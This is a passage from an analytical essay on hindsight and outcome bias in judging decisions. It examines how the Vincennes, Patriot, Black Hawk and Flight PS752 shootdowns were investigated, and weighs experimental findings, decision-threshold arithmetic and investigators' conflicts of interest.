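*The one-of-us effect in decision evaluation* (Lipshitz et al., 2001) found that sympathy of this kind can cancel the influence of the outcome. Arab and Jewish participants judged Arab or Jewish underground operations against the British in Palestine. They mostly rewarded decision makers from their own side and punished those from the other, whether the operation had succeeded or failed. An investigator from the same service as the accused may therefore be less influenced by the deaths without judging any more fairly.

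### What reduces the effect

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tried several ways to reduce these effects in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In five of the experiments, participants read about a farmer who housed fruit pickers beside a river. She did not expect a flood that year, so she spent the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children.

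The table gives the difference between ratings of the two versions in standard deviations, so a smaller number means the outcome had less influence.

| What participants did | Estimated chance of a flood | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Compared both endings side by side | Not significant | 0.49 | 0.63 |
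| Read two possible endings, then learned which had happened | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's estimate that the risk had been 5 per cent | 0.10, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking people to estimate the risk beforehand helped little, and Kneer and Skoczeń could not rule out that the small reductions were due to chance. Describing a second possible ending worked better, reducing the outcome's effect on blame by about half and on punishment by almost two-thirds. Among people in that experiment who had read only one ending, the effect was 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment.

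The expert's figure removed most of the outcome's effect on perceived risk and about half its effect on blame and punishment. But more than half the participants still put the chance of a flood above the expert's 5 per cent. The expert's figure also helped less in a second story, about a driver who sped through a junction, where it reduced the outcome's effect on blame only from 0.52 to 0.40. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories in a meta-analysis, the expert's figure still clearly reduced the outcome's effect on perceived probability.

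The experiments also suggest how hindsight leads to blame. People who learned of the flood thought the farmer had stronger reason to expect it, so they judged her more negligent and blamed her more. Punishment depended more directly on the harm. Even when participants compared the two farmers side by side, only about half punished them equally. Many people apparently believe that a worse result deserves a heavier penalty, whether or not the decision was worse. A board of inquiry could avoid some confusion by first deciding whether an officer made an error and only then considering discipline.

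Investigators of a shootdown could adapt the second-ending remedy fairly easily. They could give one reviewer the same file with a different last page, in which the contact proves to be an F-14 and hits the ship. If that reviewer finds the decision to fire sound and a colleague with the true ending does not, the disagreement comes from the outcome. According to Furze, Levy has similarly suggested showing military reviewers cases with both good and bad outcomes. The expert's figure would be harder to supply, because nobody could have calculated the chance of an Iranian air attack on a particular morning as a hydrologist might calculate the chance of a flood.

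Levy also warned that people take fewer risks if they expect others to judge them in hindsight. That could make a commander more careful about identifying a target, but it could also keep him from firing at a real attacker.

### Reconstructing what people knew

David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, who study accidents in medicine, aviation and other hazardous work, argue that investigators should ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. People usually do what makes sense to them, given what they know, what they are paying attention to and what they are trying to achieve. This idea is known as local rationality. If an action looks baffling, the investigator has probably not yet understood the situation as that person saw it.

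Before calling an action an error, an investigator should find out which displays the person who acted could see, which messages had arrived, what else needed attention and which goals conflicted. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues, who warn that knowing the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear".

A tidy timeline can have the same effect. In a hypothetical case, a commander receives 40 pieces of information in four minutes, or one every six seconds, some by voice and others on a screen. Thirty concern a separate fight, and several of the rest are wrong. One of the 40 is the altitude reading that would have shown him the aircraft was harmless.

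The investigator knows which aircraft matters, so he leaves out the 30 irrelevant items. He then corrects the times and sets the true altitude beside what people said about it. The reading is now one of ten items and plainly contradicts several others. Fogarty's timeline of the Vincennes shootdown, which he assembled from the tapes afterwards, presents the evidence this way. This is a good way to find out what happened, but nobody in the combat information center had such a timeline.

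Knowing the outcome also changes which facts look important. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. Students who believed the British had won gave an average of 5.8 to the fact that the British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Students who were told to ignore the ending showed the same pattern, and thought they would have seen the fact's importance without knowing the ending.

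An investigator who looks for a missed warning will almost always find one. Suppose each of the 40 items independently has a one-in-ten chance of suggesting an airliner even when the aircraft is a fighter. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. A crew that correctly shot down an attacker would probably have missed such a warning too, but as Baron and Hershey observe, people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. A missed warning therefore counts against a crew only if an innocent aircraft was much more likely than an attacker to produce it and the crew had a reason to pick it out from the rest.

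### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey think reviewers can sometimes use the outcome to judge a decision. If a reviewer does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result can be a clue that the decision was bad. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) again discussed when this inference is justified.

A bad outcome can be strong evidence that the person who made the decision was careless, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 captains are careless, and that each of the 1,000 meets one unidentified aircraft that is in fact harmless. Careless captains shoot it down 10 per cent of the time and careful ones 1 per cent of the time, so there are 20 shootdowns by careless captains and eight by careful ones. Someone who knows only that a captain shot down a harmless aircraft should therefore raise the estimated chance that he is careless from 20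 per cent to 71 per cent (20 of 28).

If the encounter were instead so confusing that even careful captains fired eight times in a hundred, they would cause 64 shootdowns and the careless captains would still cause 20. The chance that a captain responsible for a shootdown was careless would then be only 24 per cent, so the shootdown would be very weak evidence of carelessness.

The outcome is also a less useful clue when investigators have better evidence. If they had a complete record of what a captain saw and heard, they would learn nothing more about the quality of his decision from the outcome. They seldom have such a record, and the records of the Vincennes and Hornet shootdowns both have gaps.

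Gaps like these also make it harder to reconstruct local rationality, because that requires asking the people involved, who know the outcome too. In a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later recalled their estimates, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Witnesses may also have a reason to mislead. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful for judging decisions when the decision makers have a motive to deceive their judges about what they knew.

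Another objection to the local view is that it can excuse anything. Almost every action makes sense given some set of beliefs, and a patient investigator can usually find beliefs that fit. Lieutenant Commander Lustig's trust in his colleagues explains why he did not check the altitude himself, but it does not settle whether an officer with his duties should have done so.

Supporters of the local view can answer that they want to explain accidents and prevent the next one, and that blame is a separate matter. Fischhoff makes a related point when he calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for errors in a fallible system without trying to improve it. But the armed forces also have to decide who is fit to command, so somebody has to judge individuals.

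It is better to ask whether other people with the same training, information and deadline would have done the same than whether the action made sense to the person who took it. Investigators could test this in a simulator with crews who do not know how the original encounter ended. If most of them also fire, there is little reason to single out one officer, but if most check the altitude first, the officer who did not check bears more responsibility. However, crews in a simulator may well suspect a trick, and they know that no one will die.

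### A threshold for firing

A simple model separates the quality of a decision to fire from its result. In this model, p is the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking, and W is the harm done by destroying an innocent one. If the captain does not fire, an attacker has probability q of hitting the ship, and a hit does harm S.

If the captain fires, he suffers the loss W only when the aircraft is innocent, so his expected loss is (1 − p)W. If he holds fire, he suffers the loss S only when the aircraft is attacking and its weapon hits, so his expected loss is pqS. Firing is the better choice when

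(1 − p)W < pqS

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + qS)

The model assumes that the captain's missile always works, that destroying an attacker costs nothing, and that he must decide now.

Suppose, for illustration, that an innocent aircraft would carry 300 people, a hit on the ship would kill 200 sailors, and an attacker has an even chance of hitting the ship. The threshold is then 300 / (300 + 0.5 × 200), or 75 per cent. The table compares three captains. A good ending means that the captain destroys no innocent aircraft and the ship is not hit.

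| | Captain A | Captain B | Captain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack, on the evidence he has | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Expected deaths if he fires | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| Expected deaths if he holds fire | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| What he does | Fires | Fires | Holds fire |
| Was it the better choice? | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of a good ending | 90% | 50% | 55% |

Captain A makes the right decision, but it still has a one-in-ten chance of killing 300 innocent people. Captain B fires on evidence that gives only even odds, so half the time he destroys a real attacker. Captain C takes three times the necessary risk, but more often than not everyone survives. A reviewer who looked only at results might punish A if the innocent people died and decorate B if his target was an attacker.

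Ordinary hindsight bias could be enough to reverse the verdict on a close decision. Suppose a captain correctly puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, which is above the threshold for firing, and fires. The odds that the aircraft is innocent are one to four. If it proves innocent, a reviewer who doubles those odds, as Fischhoff's students did on average, will think they were two to four. That would make the chance of an attack only 67 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the reviewer would conclude that the captain should have held fire, even though they agree about how bad each possible mistake would be.

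People can also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. If a captain counts each of his own sailors as heavily as two strangers, S doubles to 400 and the threshold falls to 60 per cent. At 67 per cent he would fire, but a reviewer who values everyone equally would not, although neither has misread the evidence.

The formula takes p as given, and Crowe in effect did the same when he defended Captain Rogers on the basis of what Rogers believed at the time. But a captain whose estimate justifies firing may still have been wrong to trust the reports behind it. Suppose Captain A could learn for certain whether the aircraft was attacking by checking its altitude before firing. He would no longer risk killing the 300, but the delay might let an attacker launch first. If the chance of that is r, his expected loss is 0.9 × r × 0.5 × 200, or 90r. Firing at once has an expected loss of 30, so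 the check is worth making if r is below one in three.

No real altitude reading is that conclusive, and a captain facing a missile with a short flight time may have no time to check. But if one of his officers already has the right display in front of him, asking takes very little time, and a reviewer can fault the captain for not asking while accepting that he was right to fire given what he believed.

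## Who investigated the shootdowns and what they had at stake

The official investigators knew how each shootdown had ended, and many worked for organisations with a stake in the findings. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who investigated the loss of Flight 655, was director of policy and plans at US Central Command, whose forces had shot it down. Fifteen years later, the same command investigated the Patriot shootdowns, which happened in a war it had run.

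### Fogarty's inquiry and the officers above him

On the day of the shootdown, General Crist, the head of Central Command, appointed Fogarty, a member of his staff, to investigate. Rear Admiral Less, who had let the Vincennes open fire, also served under Crist. The inquiry therefore examined Crist's own forces, and Crist was the first officer to review the result. The Navy's legal manual provided for inquiries of this kind.

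According to the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty had a team of seven officers. He named Less, Captain Rogers, Lieutenant Commander Lustig and the ship's tactical action officer as parties to the inquiry. He could question anyone from the petty officers up to Less, but Admiral Crowe noted that the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf "was not a focus of the investigation". Fogarty also did not have the airliner's wreckage and flight recorder, which Iran was best placed to provide.

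The Navy sent the ship's tapes to its weapons centre at Dahlgren, and the head of the Aegis programme office led the specialists who came to Bahrain to explain them. They had an obvious interest in showing that the computer had been right, though hardly anyone else could have read the tapes. Their analysis also revealed a weakness in the ship's own equipment by showing how the IFF box's range gate had stayed over the airfield.

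Roberts cites later press reports that the team never interviewed Captain McKenna, the surface-warfare commander in Bahrain, or commanders aboard the carrier Forrestal. She takes this to mean that the inquiry needed more people, at the least. The team also had less than four weeks to investigate, and Roberts warns that investigators lose accuracy when they hurry to give the public answers.

### The withdrawn censure

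Fogarty recommended no action against anyone. Crist disagreed about Lustig and issued him a letter of censure on 5 August for failing to make sure his reports to the captain were accurate. The penalty was mild because such letters are private and do not go on an officer's record.

Crowe recommended withdrawing Lustig's censure on 18 August, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, did so the next day. Crowe explained in the US Department of Defense report that he thought Lustig's performance did not amount to culpability and that the publicity had made a private letter impossible. The second reason would have applied whatever Lustig had done. Neither reason contradicts Crist's account of what Lustig failed to check, which stayed in the published report. Another released copy of the report omits paragraph 8 of Crowe's endorsement, in which he discusses the censure.

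The Navy later decorated both officers. Rogers's Legion of Merit covered his whole command of the ship, from April 1987 to May 1989, and the citation did not mention the airliner. Lustig received a commendation medal. The medals show that the Navy had not held the shootdown against either man, but it may not have been rewarding them for it, because officers often receive such awards at the end of a tour.

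### Where Crowe went further than Fogarty

Crowe called Iran's actions the "proximate cause" of the shootdown and said Iran bore the principal responsibility. He also called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the challenges "significantly negligent". Yet Fogarty, whose opinions Crowe was endorsing, had described the warnings as ambiguous and said the pilot was probably too busy to listen. Crowe did not explain why he judged the pilot so much more harshly.

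He also blamed Iran for letting an airliner take off and fly into a gunfight. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, objected that this assumed Iran had a command system that could pass news from a few gunboats to a civilian airline within minutes, and that nobody had offered evidence of one.

Crowe had his own reasons to want this outcome. He had given the first public account of the shootdown, much of which the tapes had since contradicted, and as chairman of the Joint Chiefs he was closely associated with the Gulf operation. In his endorsement, he wrote that the captain had "no other prudent or responsible course" and praised Aegis for performing as designed. He also defended the policy that Fogarty had not examined, arguing that an Aegis cruiser was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles.

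Still, Crowe conceded that something had gone wrong on the American side when he asked for better displays and for checks on last-minute reports, so he was not simply protecting the weapon.

### Whom each explanation protected

In the parts of his report that leaked in early August 1988, Fogarty blamed the crew rather than the computer. Time reported that some people in Washington suspected the leak was meant to protect Aegis, which the Navy's 14 carrier groups depended on for their defence. "The Navy has to protect the Aegis," a congressional aide told the magazine. But the Navy had no single interest in the result, because a finding against the crew would also have embarrassed the officers who trained them and sent them to the Gulf.

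| Explanation | Whom it protects | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The crew misread accurate displays | The Aegis programme and its contractors | The crew and those who trained them |
| The displays misled the crew | The crew and their captain | The Aegis programme and its contractors |
| The captain went looking for a fight | The designers and most of the crew | The captain, and Less, who gave him permission |
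| The rules allowed too much | The captain and crew | The commanders and politicians who set the rules |
| Iran let an airliner fly into a battle | Americans at every level | Iran and its airline |

The stress explanation suited almost every American involved. It cleared the computer by explaining why sailors had misreported accurate data, and the sailors by treating their mistakes as involuntary. It also gave the Navy an uncontroversial next step, because Fogarty recommended a study of stress. That doesn't make the explanation false, and the altitude reports did conflict with the tapes. But few people besides Rogers opposed it, which made it less likely to be tested rigorously.

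Political leaders had taken public positions before Fogarty finished his investigation. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* that Vice President George Bush insisted the United States was not at fault while Fogarty's team was still at work in Bahrain. According to Time, President Reagan had already endorsed the firing as "justifiable defensive actions".

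The administration had a reason to admit more fault because it wanted to compensate the victims' families. Members of the House Armed Services Committee demanded proof that the United States was largely to blame before they would support payments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *House Panel Cool to Payments for Iran Air Victims*.

Rogers had a stake too. The explanation he favoured, that a track number had been reused, blamed the system rather than his crew. It needs evidence beyond his recollection, just as the claim that the crew made errors needs evidence beyond the Aegis office's good opinion of Aegis.

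### The United Nations agency

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying. Its Council, made up of government representatives, met in July 1988 at Iran's request and told the agency's secretary general to investigate. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), which it submitted to the International Court of Justice, explains that the investigation was limited to the facts and technical aspects of the event. Iran also wanted the Council to condemn the United States, recognise an international crime and call for compensation.

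The ICAO investigators depended on governments to cooperate, and the Council later thanked all the governments for doing so. The findings helped both the United States and Iran. UPI (1988) reported that the summary supported the American claim to have sent warnings and suggested that the airliner's crew might not have been monitoring the frequency. David Evans notes in his U.S. Naval Institute case study that the Navy told ICAO that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. The Sides had sent that warning 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired.

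ICAO (1989) also found that the airliner's crew were properly certified and qualified. This finding and the Navy's admission about the warnings leave little support for Crowe's charge of significant negligence. Central Command had missed a chance to improve the warnings. Fogarty had recommended new wording that gave an aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed, but Crist rejected it because he thought the task force's revised warning was adequate.

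In March 1989 the Council deplored the shootdown, which it attributed to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft", but did not blame any country. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that the Council had rejected a request by the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia to censure the United States. The American representative called the decision balanced, and Iran's prime minister said that "the law of the jungle" ruled such organisations.

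Governments voted on that resolution, so it is better evidence of diplomacy than of what caused the shootdown. The factual report is better evidence of the cause, because Iran and the United States had opposite interests and both cooperated with the investigation. Iran had its own interest in the matter. Two months after the resolution, it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, where it argued that the airliner had been flying in Iranian airspace.

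### Congress and the psychologists

Congressional committees were independent of the Pentagon, but they started from its report. Roberts records that Fogarty testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 September 1988, along with Rear Admiral Robert Kelly of the Joint Staff. On 6 October, the House committee's defence panel heard five psychologists, including Baruch Fischhoff, whose experiments had begun the study of hindsight bias.

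The psychologists spoke for the American Psychological Association and worked from the published report. They warned that complicated automated equipment can isolate people who most need to talk to each other (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Their profession gained research money from a finding that stress and technology had caused the error, though they may have believed the finding anyway.

The same committee asked psychologists to check the official finding on an explosion that killed 47 sailors aboard the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, whereas the experts in the Vincennes case mostly built on the official finding. The Navy had blamed the Iowa explosion on a dead sailor, Clayton Hartwig, relying mainly on an FBI analysis of his state of mind. *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident* (1993) describes how 12 psychologists reviewed that analysis and helped lead the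 committee to criticise it strongly.

### What the 1992 dispute proves

The dispute over the ship's position is the best evidence that officials misled the public, though it is weaker evidence against Fogarty. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bush told the United Nations in 1988 that Iranian vessels had started the fight by attacking a neutral vessel and then the Vincennes. Officials also said the cruiser was in international waters, a claim the Pentagon gave up only in July 1992.

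Fogarty's team recorded the crossing in text that the Pentagon declassified only later. Bush spoke before Fogarty finished, so he may have believed what he said. The officials who left the public account uncorrected after reading the finished report did not have that excuse.

However, ICAO's report gave the ship's true position from American data, and the Council lifted the restriction on the report in December 1988. A government determined to keep the position secret would hardly have given it to a UN agency. The record is at least as consistent with officials preferring not to correct a convenient statement as with an organised cover-up.

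The correction weakens Crowe's conclusion about Iran more than Fogarty's conclusions about the crew, because the ship's position did not affect what its displays showed. Crowe wrote that Iran was principally responsible, partly because the Iranians had started the surface fight. Cox, the Navy's own historian, now writes that the Vincennes fired first in the main engagement, from inside Iranian waters, and that Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission. The earlier shots at the helicopter still support Crowe's conclusion, but he did not mention the crossing into Iranian waters in his endorsement.

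Senator Sam Nunn, who had chaired the 1988 Senate hearing, asked the Pentagon to review its files and question Kelly and Less, which meant the Pentagon would again investigate suspicions about itself.

### The British board, Central Command and the Defense Science Board

The Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado through a board of inquiry, which it usually uses to establish how a serious incident happened and to prevent another. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, by the British MPs who scrutinise public spending, records that the board took 12 months. The ministry's target was 14 weeks. The board had to wait for a study of the aircraft's IFF by QinetiQ, a defence research company, and had trouble getting American technical data in a form that British systems could use.

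The Royal Air Force board had strong reason to blame Patriot, because an American missile had killed two of the service's airmen. But three of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the Tornado's transponder, the air routes and the instructions to aircrew, which could embarrass the RAF and the coalition's air planners. The board knew Patriot mainly through information the Americans supplied, so it was better placed to find faults in the RAF's own aircraft than in the missile system.

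Other British inquiries met the same obstacle. After an American A-10 killed a British soldier in the same war, the ministry spent months trying to persuade the United States to declassify its report and finally published a heavily redacted version.

Central Command blamed the Tornado shootdown only on a faulty transponder, not on the soldiers. This also left Central Command itself without blame, although it had set up the headquarters that ran both the air routes and the missile batteries. In the Hornet case, Central Command published only a summary.

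The Defense Science Board's review had a wider remit. The *DSB Newsletter* (2005) states that the task force was to assess Patriot's logistics, doctrine, training and equipment, and to understand the causes of every fratricide involving it. One of the review's two sponsors was the Pentagon's top acquisition official, whose office was responsible for buying weapons such as Patriot.

The Defense Science Board summary lists ten members, including the two chairmen. They included employees of the defence contractors General Dynamics and SAIC, and two people from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does military research. None of the ten worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, though Raytheon briefed the task force on how the system had performed. The government adviser, Michael Eison, came from the Army office that managed Patriot and gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting. Later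 speakers were more varied and included the Army's inspector general, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators and Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who spoke three times.

The task force criticised Patriot's software, displays and automatic operation, although its members' connections might have made them lenient. Such criticism does not necessarily hurt contractors, because they may be paid to build the improvements. The task force also called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Its full report is still classified, so outsiders can check its recommendations against only a few pages of reasoning.

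### The suit against Raytheon

Nathan White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon in 2007 for herself, his estate and their three children. She alleged that Patriot had often mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, and that Raytheon had known this and sold the system anyway. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the family had earlier asked the company for $20 million. A court could have forced both sides to produce documents and answer questions under oath. No other inquiry into the Hornet shootdown had done that in public.

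Raytheon first argued that the case was about the Army's decision to deploy Patriot and that this decision was not a matter for judges. Judge Richard Stearns rejected this argument in December 2007, and the two sides began to gather evidence. The family asked to question three current or former Army officers, and Raytheon asked the Army for its investigation reports. In September 2008 the secretary of the Army, Peter Geren, claimed that the evidence contained state secrets.

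Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, describes two categories of secret. The first was technical information about Patriot, including its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the software that classifies targets. The second was the rules of engagement and orders for the battery that shot White down. Stearns read a classified statement from Geren, accepted the secrecy claim and dismissed the suit.

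He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but thought that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without the secrets. He did not find that Patriot had worked properly. The decision had a precedent. Winter, an appeals judge, had also cited state secrets when he upheld the dismissal of a suit against the makers of a missile-defence system that allegedly failed to protect an American frigate.

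Raytheon's proposed defence shows how an interest can shape an account. A military contractor can escape liability for a design if the government approved the specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government. It therefore helped Raytheon to argue that the Army had long known Patriot could misidentify targets and had accepted the risk. It also helped to argue that soldiers' later mistakes had broken the causal link between the design and White's death.

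Raytheon cited an August 2003 letter by the commander of US naval forces under Central Command for many of those mistakes. According to Stearns' summary of the company's argument, the tactical director had apparently failed to call up more data on the target before firing, against the air commander's instructions. He and others had also failed to order the missiles to destroy themselves in flight. An AWACS radar plane had correctly tracked White's aircraft as friendly, but the military had not linked Patriot to the AWACS.

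The letter supplies details missing from Central Command's summary, but it came from the Navy, which also had an interest in the case because it had lost a pilot. The letter criticised the Army, but it also raised the possibility that White had not switched on his IFF. That did not help the Navy, so the letter was not simply an attack on another service.

Raytheon's description of a director "deciding to launch" also conflicts with Hawley's account, in which the launch was automatic. The difference mattered in court because a deliberate human decision would have made it easier for Raytheon to blame the Army, while an unexpected automatic launch would have drawn attention to the system. Because the information that could settle the question was secret, Raytheon avoided a trial and the Army avoided having its orders examined in public.

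### What auditors found in the Black Hawk inquiry

The GAO, which audits for Congress, checked another American inquiry much more closely. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds. For *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), its review of the Air Force investigation, the GAO interviewed more than 160 people and studied 25 volumes of the investigation board's evidence.

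In 42 days, the board traced a chain of events from unclear guidance at the top to mistakes by an AWACS crew and the F-15 pilots. But the auditors found three faults in its account.

The board left out the pilots' duty to report an unknown aircraft to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS. It quoted a commander who said this officer had no authority to stop the encounter, although better-informed witnesses said he did. The board's president also blamed the missing IFF response on the Black Hawks' use of the wrong code. A later analysis indicated that the F-15s should have received responses to some of their queries regardless of which code the helicopters used.

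All three faults made Air Force personnel look better, and the third moved some blame to the Army. The auditors did not comment on this pattern, and they found no evidence that commanders had improperly influenced the board. The pattern could also have arisen by chance. If each fault was equally likely to favour or harm the Air Force, all three would favour it one time in eight.

Officials told the auditors that F-15 pilots had shown poor discipline, that rivalry with F-16 pilots had grown intense, and that nothing had required the pilots to hurry. Air Force regulations allowed the board to look into such matters but did not require it to, which may explain some of the board's omissions.

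The auditors had less access to the disciplinary process that followed. Military authorities investigated 14 officers. A court-martial acquitted one, ten received letters ranging from counselling to reprimand, and three faced no action. The Department of Defense refused to let GAO interview the officers who had made these decisions, arguing that congressional questions would threaten the independence of military justice. The auditors found no improper influence here either, but they had been unable to question the people most likely to know of any.

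### What investigators look for

Investigators can favour certain causes even when they have no stake in the result. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight manuals for accident investigators in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Each manual contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. They argued that the causes an investigator finds reflect those assumptions.

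Explanations of the Vincennes shootdown tended to match the field or method of the people who offered them. The doctors Fogarty consulted offered a psychological explanation, and Dotterway, who treated the ship as a system of feedback loops, found missing feedback. Roberts recommended teams from mixed disciplines because she expected psychologists to find problems in individuals and sociologists to find them in organisations.

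The AI Incident Database lists the Hornet shootdown as *Incident 445*. According to its description, Patriot misidentified the aircraft and prompted an operator to fire, but an automatic classifier limited to one main cause from a fixed list labeled the cause "AI". The entry also wrongly attributes the Patriot to the Navy.

In a second study, in 2010, Lundberg's team interviewed 22 Swedish investigators. Many stopped their analysis when they reached a cause with a practical remedy. The Navy could carry out Fogarty's recommendations on displays, training and stress research, but only officials far above him could have decided to keep Aegis cruisers out of the Gulf. Neither Swedish study had different teams investigate the same accident, so we cannot tell from them how much a model changes the result.

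In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her idea only partly fits the Vincennes case. Officials blamed human error and praised Aegis, but they punished nobody, and Lustig could have checked a display that was correct. The idea better fits the tactical director in the Hornet case, who had seconds to act and may not have expected his order to launch anything. Raytheon listed his conduct first among the Army's failures, and the Army's board recommended a reprimand for him, but Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

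### Motive is not proof

Almost everyone who has explained these shootdowns had something to gain, so having a stake is not enough to discredit an explanation. To prove distortion, critics need to show that someone had contrary evidence and omitted or misstated it. The uncorrected claim about the Vincennes's position meets that test. Crowe's charge against the airliner's pilot comes close, because he had Fogarty's opinion of the warnings when he made it. The withdrawn censure does not meet it, because Carlucci changed a penalty but left the facts in print.

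An investigator's stake in the outcome should still affect how much weight a finding gets. Suppose, for illustration, that a military inquiry clears 95 per cent of crews who were not at fault and 70 per cent of crews who were. A finding that clears a crew then multiplies the odds that they were not at fault by only about 1.4 (95/70). A finding against a crew is much stronger evidence, because it is six times as likely if they were at fault as if they were not (30 per cent compared with 5).

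By this reasoning, Fogarty's and Central Command's opinions that nobody was negligent deserve little weight by themselves. The facts Fogarty published against his own side deserve much more. He reported that the airliner had climbed throughout, had never sent a military code and had stayed in its airway. Those findings contradicted the crew, the ship's first written report and the country's most senior officer. Crist added a blunt account of Lustig's failure to look at his display, and Carlucci approved its release within seven weeks of the shootdown.

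Critics of the official account, including Dotterway, have relied heavily on that record. Nobody outside the government can yet examine the Hornet shootdown in the same way, because much of the evidence remains secret.

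## Two later shootdowns: Flight PS752 and the USS Gettysburg

In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner near Tehran, and in December 2024 an American Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Most of the explanations from 1988 and 2003 came up again, but investigators criticized the people who fired more harshly. Iran blamed an operator who had acted without permission, and the US Navy condemned the cruiser captain's decision to fire.

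### Flight PS752: the Iranian account

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran for Kyiv at 6.12 am on 8 January 2020. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the US drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, and its Revolutionary Guards had moved mobile missile launchers around the capital. One launcher fired twice at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

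Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and several blamed an engine fire, before they admitted a "human error". In July 2020 Iran's civil aviation authority described a chain of mistakes. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) lists among these a misaligned guidance system and a decision to fire without authorisation. The South China Morning Post reported that the authority put the misalignment at 107 degrees and thought it had "initiated a hazard chain". The final report, in March 2021, gave 105 degrees.

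If the airport lay south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 135 degrees, an error of that size would have made an aircraft over it appear at 240 degrees, roughly the direction of Iraq. The aircraft's apparent course would have shifted by the same amount, so a jet flying north-west after take-off would have seemed to be heading east-north-east, towards Tehran.

By the Iranian account, the operator was examining the target by 06:13:56. He tried to report it to his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message never arrived and is not in the centre's recordings. He waited 20 seconds for an answer, then fired. According to the factual report, as quoted by OPSGROUP, operators who cannot reach the centre and have no order "are not authorised to fire". A Guards general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, had told reporters that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but on this timeline he had 43.

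### What the Canadian team added

Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. Its government set up a forensic team of public servants, who used classified intelligence as well as public evidence. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), accepts much of Iran's account. The team thought the launcher was probably misaligned, the operator probably mistook the airliner for an attacker, and he very probably needed his commanders' approval to fire. They knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that he had fired without it, and they found no evidence of a planned attack on the aircraft. These conclusions are somewhat more credible because Canada was seeking reparations from Iran and had good reason to look for something worse.

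The team disagreed with Iran about why one man's mistakes were enough to destroy an airliner. Iran had put its air defences on their highest alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace over Tehran open and sent airlines no warning. It judged the risk of misidentification to be low. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was a requirement for military clearance before departure. The flight had obtained it, so the civil and military coordination centre knew about the flight. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, notes that Iran has never shown whether this information reached the missile unit.

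Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that morning. The Canadian team argued that the operator must have asked his commanders about some of them, and that the commanders should have noticed he was reporting aircraft in the wrong place. Iran's account contradicts this. Iran claims that the crew introduced the misalignment when they moved the launcher at 04:54, and kept the system on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If so, Flight 752 may have been the first departure the operator saw on the misaligned display.

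The Canadians found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have sat on standby for more than an hour. If they are right, four other airliners took off while the launcher was misaligned, and the operator fired at none of them, most likely because his commanders told him they were airliners. In that case, the call to the coordination centre would have been the only thing protecting each flight, and on the fifth occasion the call failed. The earlier flights would also count against the operator, because he had just watched several similar tracks turn out to be harmless. But the Canadian team inferred these conversations from Iran's stated procedures and had no recordings of them.

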